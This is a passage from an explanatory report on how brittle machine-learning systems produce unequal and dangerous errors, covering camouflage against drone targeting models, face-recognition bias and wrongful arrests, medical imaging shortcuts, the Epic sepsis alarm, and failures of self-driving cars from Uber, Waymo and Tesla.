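Armies have always used disguises, and people fall for them too, so arguably little of this is new. Humphreys accepts that engineers can retrain a model once they know the trick, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Retraining would take thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, he says, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". Moore made the same complaint about tyres. If an army needs six months to correct its model, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

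Suppose that each new pattern works until the drones get a corrected model, and that the enemy then needs three days to notice the losses and repaint the trucks. If each correction takes six months, the trucks are disguised about 98% of the time. Central Command's goal in 2024 was to let its own analysts build a custom vision model in seven days or less. A seven-day correction would still leave the trucks disguised 70% of the time. Corrections would have to take less than three days to bring that below half.

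The calculation is pessimistic for the defender because it assumes that learning one pattern doesn't help a model with others. Training on many invented patterns at once might teach it to ignore paint, much as random patches helped the ARMOR detector. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to prepare a model for an endless supply of patterns. The enemy also has to paint every truck, while the defender trains one model and copies it to every drone.

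But copying the software also spreads its weakness. If ten human operators each had an even chance of falling for a disguise, and judged independently, all ten would fall for it about once in a thousand times. Ten drones with the same software, looking at the same truck from similar angles, will mostly succeed or fail together. Human analysts aren't fully independent either, since they share training and manuals, but one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest within minutes. A fleet that mixes different models, or adds thermal cameras, is harder to fool with a single painted disguise.

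How long retraining takes depends on institutions as much as on computers. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) draws on her time as director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery. She writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model as adversaries adapt, and that approval procedures prevent models from being updated. RAND's estimate of days or weeks for a fix looks optimistic for an organisation like that. Ukraine may be quicker. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026) reports that a spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's military technology programme, acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said Ukraine was adapting faster, though he gave no figures.

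Some of the delay is needed for testing. Pierson notes that a model used for targeting must be shown to work across different sensors, conditions and times, because confusing one type of tank with another can have legal and military consequences. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on a striped pattern may start flagging a logo on a civilian van. An army that cuts retraining from six months to a week has less time to check whether its retrained drones make that mistake.

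## How brittleness produces discrimination

A machine-learning system can score well on average and still fail more often for some groups than for others. One reason is that the same blur, poor light or turned head changes its answer more easily for some people. This can lead to a wrongful arrest or a missed illness even when nobody attacks the system or intends harm.

### Distance from the decision boundary

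Training lowers the average loss over all examples. If 95% of the examples show one group of people and 5% show another, an improvement for the larger group lowers the average 19 times as much as an equal improvement for the smaller one. Training therefore adjusts the weights mainly to suit the larger group. The network may still classify the smaller group's pictures correctly, but those pictures may lie closer to the decision boundary. Dark or blurred training pictures can have the same effect, because they contain less of the detail that separates one category from another.

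Suppose a classifier gives every picture of group A a score 3 points on the correct side of the boundary, and every picture of group B a score only 1.5 points on the correct side, so it makes no mistakes with either group. Blur then shifts each score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 0.13% of group A's pictures cross the boundary, compared with 6.7% of group B's, so errors are about 50 times as common for group B, whose scores started half as far from the boundary.

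Nanda, Dooley and colleagues call such a difference in distance "robustness bias" in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020). In their illustration, a classifier gets every example right, but a small change could flip the results for 70% of one subgroup and only 30% of another. An audit that compared error rates on ordinary pictures would not detect this bias.

Nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary in a deep network, so the team estimated upper and lower limits. An attack that changes the answer gives the upper limit. The guaranteed radius from randomised smoothing gives the lower limit, though the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version of the network. The team tested several common networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph. In all of them, faces labelled Black tended to be closer to the boundary than the rest, and faces labelled Asian tended to be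 further away.

Since the networks agreed, the cause probably lies partly in the pictures. But the team didn't vary how many pictures each group had, so the study can't show that a shortage of pictures was the cause. Age may also have contributed. Faces of people under 15 were more robust and those of people aged 40 to 60 less robust, so a group with many children in the collection would look more robust.

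Larrazabal and others (2020) did vary the share of each sex in the training data, using collections of chest X-rays that ranged from all male to all female. The classifiers diagnosed whichever sex was scarce less accurately. This is better evidence that scarcity itself does harm, although the study measured accuracy, not distance from the decision boundary.

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added noise and other damage to photographs and ran them through commercial and academic face detectors, which find a face before other software tries to recognise it. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and in dim photographs. In face searches, however, women usually get more false matches than men, so the disadvantaged group depends on the task.

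### Adversarial training can widen the gap

Making the whole network more robust might seem to solve the problem. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training protects some categories much better than others. They measured this on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 brightness steps:

| Share of pictures misclassified | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
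| Ordinary pictures, normal training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacked pictures, normal training | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked pictures, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of cat and car images, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training favours categories that are easy to recognise, and they prove it for a simple case in which one category varies more than the other.

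For example, suppose the scores of an easy category cluster around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of a hard category around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that makes the fewest mistakes overall, −0.34, misclassifies 5% of the easy category and 12% of the hard one. An attacker who can move every score by 1 point in effect moves the two centres to −1 and 1, and the best boundary against that attacker is 0.24. On unaltered examples, this boundary misclassifies 1% of the easy category and 19% of the hard one.

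The real network did worse than this on ordinary pictures, because errors roughly tripled for cars as well as cats. The gap between their error rates therefore grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, while the ratio hardly changed. The difference is clearer under attack, where normal training left both categories defenceless and adversarial training protected about two thirds of the cars but only a sixth of the cats.

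These categories are objects, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face identification system trained this way might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they didn't test one. *GF-Score* (2026) lists later methods that try to even out the protection, for instance by adapting the strength of the training attacks to each category.

### One threshold for everyone

Face recognition is the best-studied case of unequal errors. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

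According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positive rates differ between groups when strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers in another. This can happen if the training pictures included too few people from the higher-scoring group, so the network never learned to tell them apart well. Suppose strangers' scores average 0.4 in group A and 0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A threshold of 0.8 gives about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons for group A and 135 for group B. Operators still use a single threshold because the system usually can't adjust to the person in the picture.

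False negatives depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height may catch a very tall person's face at an angle.

Public concern grew after *Gender Shades* reported in 2018 that systems guessing gender from faces had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. NIST then tested identification and reported in 2019 that most algorithms performed differently for different groups. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, wrote in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that false matches for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but stressed that almost all the rates were still below 1%.

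A false match rate applies to each comparison, so a low rate is less reassuring for a police search than for unlocking a phone. At one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search through 100,000 photographs would produce about ten false matches.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) shows that differences in false match rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The collection contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which allows more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference. NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate, but that their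 error rates generally still differ between groups. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, with exceptions.

### The British police search

British police search a national database of custody photographs for people they can't identify. In December 2025 the government published a test of the police's search software, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that testers searched about 180,000 custody photographs for 401 volunteers. Without a threshold, the top result was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone who was in the collection.

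The testers also searched for volunteers who weren't in the database, so that any match would be false. At a threshold of 0.8, 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of searches for Black people returned at least one false match. The rate for white people is very uncertain because it is based on so few errors. But even if chance made that rate too low and the rate for Black people too high, the rate for Black people would probably still be more than 20 times as high.

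NIST recommends setting the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches. In the British test, that would have reduced false matches but increased the number of people missed:

| Threshold | False matches, white | False matches, Black | Missed, white | Missed, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 5,500 | 1,300 | 800 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 600 | 3,100 | 3,200 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 8,700 | 13,100 |

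False matches are counted per 100,000 searches for people who aren't in the collection, and misses per 100,000 searches for people who are. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise here, but it might not be for blurrier pictures or a different collection. The real database holds more than 19 million photographs, over a hundred times as many as the test, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

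Averages by race also hide a large difference between women and men. At 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A police force that compared only Black men with white men would have missed most of the gap.

A false match mainly endangers the person whose photograph is in the database. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so more innocent people become suspects in groups with high false-match rates.

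### From a car park camera to a jail cell

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store's car park. He learned it was stolen and went to the sheriff's office. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work there when the seller was in Jacksonville.

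The software mistakenly gave the wrong man a high score. NIST warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match, so "85 percent" didn't mean that Richardson was probably the seller. Developers choose their own scales, so 85 may be a strong score on one and weak on another. If the real seller wasn't in the database, every name the software could return was wrong.

The officers then made mistakes of their own. The only other identification step that Reason could find was a photo line-up, which they showed to the buyer and his brother. The line-up wasn't an independent check on the software's match. As the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, explains in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, the software picks someone because he resembles the culprit, and police then surround his photograph with photographs of people who resemble him. An innocent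 man may well be the person in the line-up who looks most like the culprit. Calling Richardson's employer would have been a better test, because his working hours were evidence that didn't depend on his appearance.

Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina, and he spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in Jacksonville. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. Reason doesn't name the algorithm or give its error rates, so its account doesn't show whether a poor image or lower accuracy for a particular group caused the match.

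Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar mistake with Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. After facial recognition software matched her to a bank's surveillance video, an officer compared the image with her driving licence and social media photographs, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. This check only confirmed the resemblance that had produced the false match. Bank records eventually showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

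The ACLU has identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition matches. The true number may be higher, since the count excludes people who plead guilty or never learn about the search. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed another victim to sue a detective, ruling that an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" can't justify an arrest, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

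### Patients and shoppers

In medicine, false negatives may matter more. Seyyed-Kalantari and others (2021) trained classifiers on large collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the classifiers labelled an ill patient healthy. This error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used such a classifier to decide whose X-rays a doctor should read first, these patients would wait longer.

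Bernhardt and others (2022) replied that flaws in the data could produce similar gaps. For instance, disease may be more common in one group, and some of the labels that researchers treat as correct are wrong. The original study also used ordinary X-rays, so it is evidence of unequal accuracy but doesn't show that a new scanner or a badly positioned patient would affect one group more than another.

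Shops, like the police, have had trouble with false positives. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Federal regulators found more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

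### Bias and brittleness

Some of these cases look more like bias than brittleness, but a failure can be both. This happens when a change that people would ignore, such as dimmer light, changes one group's results more often than another's. It also happens when a developer sets a threshold using mostly one population and a customer applies it to another. This is distribution shift, and it will produce more false matches than the customer expects. A targeting system trained on one country's civilians could fail in the same way in another country.

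Brittleness and discrimination can each occur without the other. A hospital model that fails at a new site may fail for every patient there. In the British test, the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed, but the software still confused Black women with each other far more often than it did white men. Nothing had disturbed the pictures, so a better camera wouldn't have helped, though more varied training pictures might have.

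Police also influence the outcome through their choice of whom to search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. With a loose threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top false matches, while white men made up 69% and 29%. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false matches and white men 4%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

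Reducing either brittleness or unfairness can make the other worse. Xu and colleagues showed that adversarial training, which is meant to make a model less brittle, can make its error rates less equal. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that making a model fairer can also make it more brittle. Developers can equalise error rates by moving the decision boundary, but the new boundary may be closer to the training examples on average. The results are then fairer on clear pictures but easier to flip with a small change. A developer who measures only fairness or only brittleness may not notice that the other has got worse.

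### Whether the best systems have closed the gap

Defenders of face recognition attribute these problems to poor or outdated software. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that NIST's 2019 study had found "undetectable" differences between groups for the most accurate search algorithms. Britain plans to use an algorithm from another company, Idemia, in a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm had no significant variation between groups and a hit rate of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. These findings, together with the NIST result in which no group's rate was more than three times the comparison group's, are good evidence that large gaps are avoidable.

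The reply is weaker for the pictures that police often have. NIST measured the gaps by searching for visa-style photographs, while a surveillance camera may catch a small, blurred face from above. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, says a recent leading algorithm will find a person who is in the database if the picture stays within a "capture envelope" of limits on factors such as blur, angle and lighting. His talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), also gives examples from outside that envelope, in which very low-resolution pictures of different people got high similarity scores and turning the head raised both kinds of error.

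Face-recognition algorithms now work under a wider range of conditions. In Grother's own demonstration, algorithms found his 2004 portrait among 12 million others from a picture in which his head was turned 90 degrees. But this was a single search for a man who was in the collection, so it doesn't show how often the algorithms would wrongly match the picture to someone else if he weren't.

Studies of low-quality images differ on which groups are most affected. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that blur and low resolution can greatly increase false matches, and that with such images the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and white people. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), which used artificial faces, found that errors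 rose most for marginalised racial and gender groups. It found many more false negatives than false positives, and concluded that false positives were most likely when the image looked ideal. NIST says that poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully worked out when each happens.

Better algorithms also help only if the police adopt them. British police use a version of Cognitec's software that was released in 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave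 them fewer potential suspects.

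## Dangerous errors in driving and medicine

An automated Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, even though its sensors were working, the road was dry and there was street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public accounts of an automated system failing without an attacker.

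### The Tempe crash, second by second

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from what things with that label usually do. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever a label changed, the software used only the positions recorded after the change. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

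| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
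| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Her positions over those seconds would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. When a label lasted long enough for the software to make a new prediction, it was that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, she was already too far into the lane for the car to do so.

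The software then did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't warn the operator when it began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision. In that situation, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

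The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and took 1.4 seconds to build up to that. Under those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away, too close to stop within the limits. Braking immediately at the car's full force would still have made the impact much slower.

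The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have braked, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated its own revised software, which kept an object's earlier positions, and found that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's result is encouraging, but the test wasn't hard because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

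Brittle recognition was only part of the failure. The system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, but people had written the rule that discarded her earlier positions when the label changed. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's operators said they routinely met such pedestrians. More training images might have made the label more stable without correcting the rule. The investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

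### Recognition and planning

A driving system can fail to recognise what is in front of it, or recognise the scene correctly and plan the wrong response. A better detector helps only with the first problem, and several recent failures were planning errors.

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped beside such a bus in Atlanta, then steered around its front and drove past its left side while children were getting off on the right. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation and said in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19, including one in which a student was still in the road, according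 to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars have a feature designed to keep them out of the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. The failure was in planning, since the cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus. The feature had not caused this problem before, so the change to prediction had made another part of the software dangerous.

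Waymo installed a correction in November 2025 and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Two months later, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

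In another planning failure, in April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40-mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather where they might meet such water. Restricting where and when a brittle system operates is often the quickest protection, but someone has to predict where it will fail.

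In April, Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software either didn't recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the cars in June. After further incidents, California barred them from its freeways in November, and the company stopped using freeways across the country.

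The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) also describes a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Cummings had used an officer directing traffic as her example of a task that needs knowledge of the situation.

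The clearest recent failures of recognition involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. It relies only on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Like a user shown a classifier's misleading confidence score, the driver got no useful signal that the system had become unreliable. In some crashes, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

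### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR reports that independent analyses also found its cars safer than human drivers. This is strong evidence of an average improvement, but weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, and Waymo passed 100 million miles only in July 2025, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers might have killed nobody by then.

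A machine that is safer on average can also be more dangerous in particular situations. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance, one of them near a school bus, while a driverless fleet injures nine people over the same distance, five of them near school buses. The fleet causes 91% fewer injuries overall but five times as many near school buses. These numbers are invented, and no Waymo has hit anyone while passing a school bus in this way. Parents could reasonably object to such a fleet, even though replacing it with human drivers would injure far more people.

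Human drivers also pass stopped buses. At the Austin stop where the remote worker gave the wrong answer, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus in addition to the Waymo. A fair comparison would count how many times human drivers and Waymos each pass a stopped bus per hundred encounters. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

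Comparisons are harder still when a careful human driver might also have crashed. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. Even if the car's detector worked perfectly, the car may have been going too fast for a place where children were likely to appear.

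### The X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Medical software can also fail unnoticed when a new hospital adopts it. In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana as well. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

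A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It seemed much better on the combined group because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped greatly in predicting pneumonia.

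Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for a "model" that ignored the X-ray and used only the name of the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did. If one X-ray of each kind is picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, in which case ranking by hospital orders them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. Together, these give an AUC of about 0.86.

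Nobody had told the network which hospital each picture came from, but another network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. Clues included the small labels that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether recognizing the hospital explained the first network's high score, the team made new training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates differed about tenfold, the network did better on new patients from those two hospitals but no better in Indiana. When the rates were equal, its performance held up in Indiana.

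This is good evidence that networks will use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut, much as a classifier may use grass to recognise a cow. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on data from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their original hospital, so moving to a new site doesn't always worsen performance.

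### A sepsis alarm outside its home

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. When Wong and others (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they measured 0.63.

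At the tested threshold, the alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so the alarm would have caught 22 of them, missed 44 and raised about 160 false alarms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined this study with two other outside studies and found an average score of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

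The model was a kind of weighted sum, far simpler than a deep network, so complexity didn't cause this brittleness. One probable cause is that it counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by using the doctor's existing suspicion, and its success would depend on local prescribing habits.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

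| Health system | Threshold needed (0–100) | AUC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, where the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Its ranking of patients was also consistent with Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. But the same score meant very different things at different sites, even after each had adjusted the model. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases.

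So newer models can work at new sites, provided that somebody checks and adjusts them there. Among Epic's other tools, the model for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside studies, against the company's 0.80, while the end-of-life model scored 0.76 against 0.89. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

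### Are clinicians worse?

Wong and colleagues also compared the alarm with doctors. In the cases it caught, the alarm typically sounded 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the site. But the comparison leaves out the cases the alarm missed, some of which doctors may have caught early. The alarm was also in use at the time, so doctors may have placed some of those orders in response to it.

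A fairer method is to assign patients at random, as Hernström and others (2025) did in a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC. But the trial tested radiologists and software working together in one country's screening programme, and its average results can't show how the software would perform with a scanner whose images it has never processed.

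### Who would attack a medical image?

Finlayson and others (2019) showed that small computed changes to skin photographs, eye scans and chest X-rays could make medical classifiers misread them. They thought the most likely attackers were people in the healthcare system with money at stake. If an insurer used software to decide whether a mole needed surgery, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph to get the operation approved. A company running a drug trial might want to alter scans so that its drug appeared to work.

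Someone who alters a medical image for billing fraud has a big advantage over someone who puts stickers on road signs, because they can change the digital file directly and the pattern doesn't have to work through a camera. They also have simpler options, such as submitting another patient's image or exaggerating the diagnosis on the bill. Altering the image with a computed pattern would appeal mainly to someone who expects a person to compare the image with the patient. No fraud of this kind is publicly known, and a model's decision threshold copied from another hospital would put a patient in more danger.

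### Counting attacks and ordinary errors

Regulators have not blamed any of these driving failures on an attacker. That supports the view that ordinary errors cause most of the harm, but doesn't prove it, because the records are poor even for ordinary errors. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator thinks some crashes may have gone unreported.

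The regulator's follow-up letter is a good model for what companies should record. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which would turn a count of crashes into a rate. For every crash, NHTSA also asks for the software version, the speed at impact, the time since the last warning, and the video.

Video would also help investigators look for attacks. They could erase a suspicious sticker from the recording and rerun the software. If the error disappeared, the sticker probably caused it. If replacing the sticker with a random pattern of the same size had little effect, someone had probably computed the sticker's pattern to fool the software. A simpler check for hospitals would be to keep the scanner's original file and compare it with the one the classifier received.

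Investigators should apply these checks to a random sample of failures, including minor ones, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. If they examined 300 failures and found no attack, they could be 95% confident that attacks caused less than about 1% of failures of that kind. They would also need to record how much harm each failure did, since a few attacks aimed at causing deaths could matter more than thousands of missed signs.

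Some cases are neither ordinary errors nor adversarial examples. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They deliberately used an ordinary weakness, without computing a pattern to fool the system. Counting such cases as ordinary errors would make attackers look rarer than they are, while counting them as adversarial examples might lead engineers to spend money on defences against computed patterns, which would not help against cones.

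## Mistaken targets in war

After the Uber crash in Arizona, investigators could publish what the car's software had calculated at each moment. Armies almost never release such records after a mistaken strike, so the public has to rely on wreckage, outside tests and anonymous officials. The causes differ from case to case, and nobody has shown that an enemy caused any of these strikes by fooling a machine.

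### Missiles seen from above

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental target-recognition software. The software did well when it used a sensor to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then switched to another sensor, and the software had to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in the second case, although its confidence was 90%.

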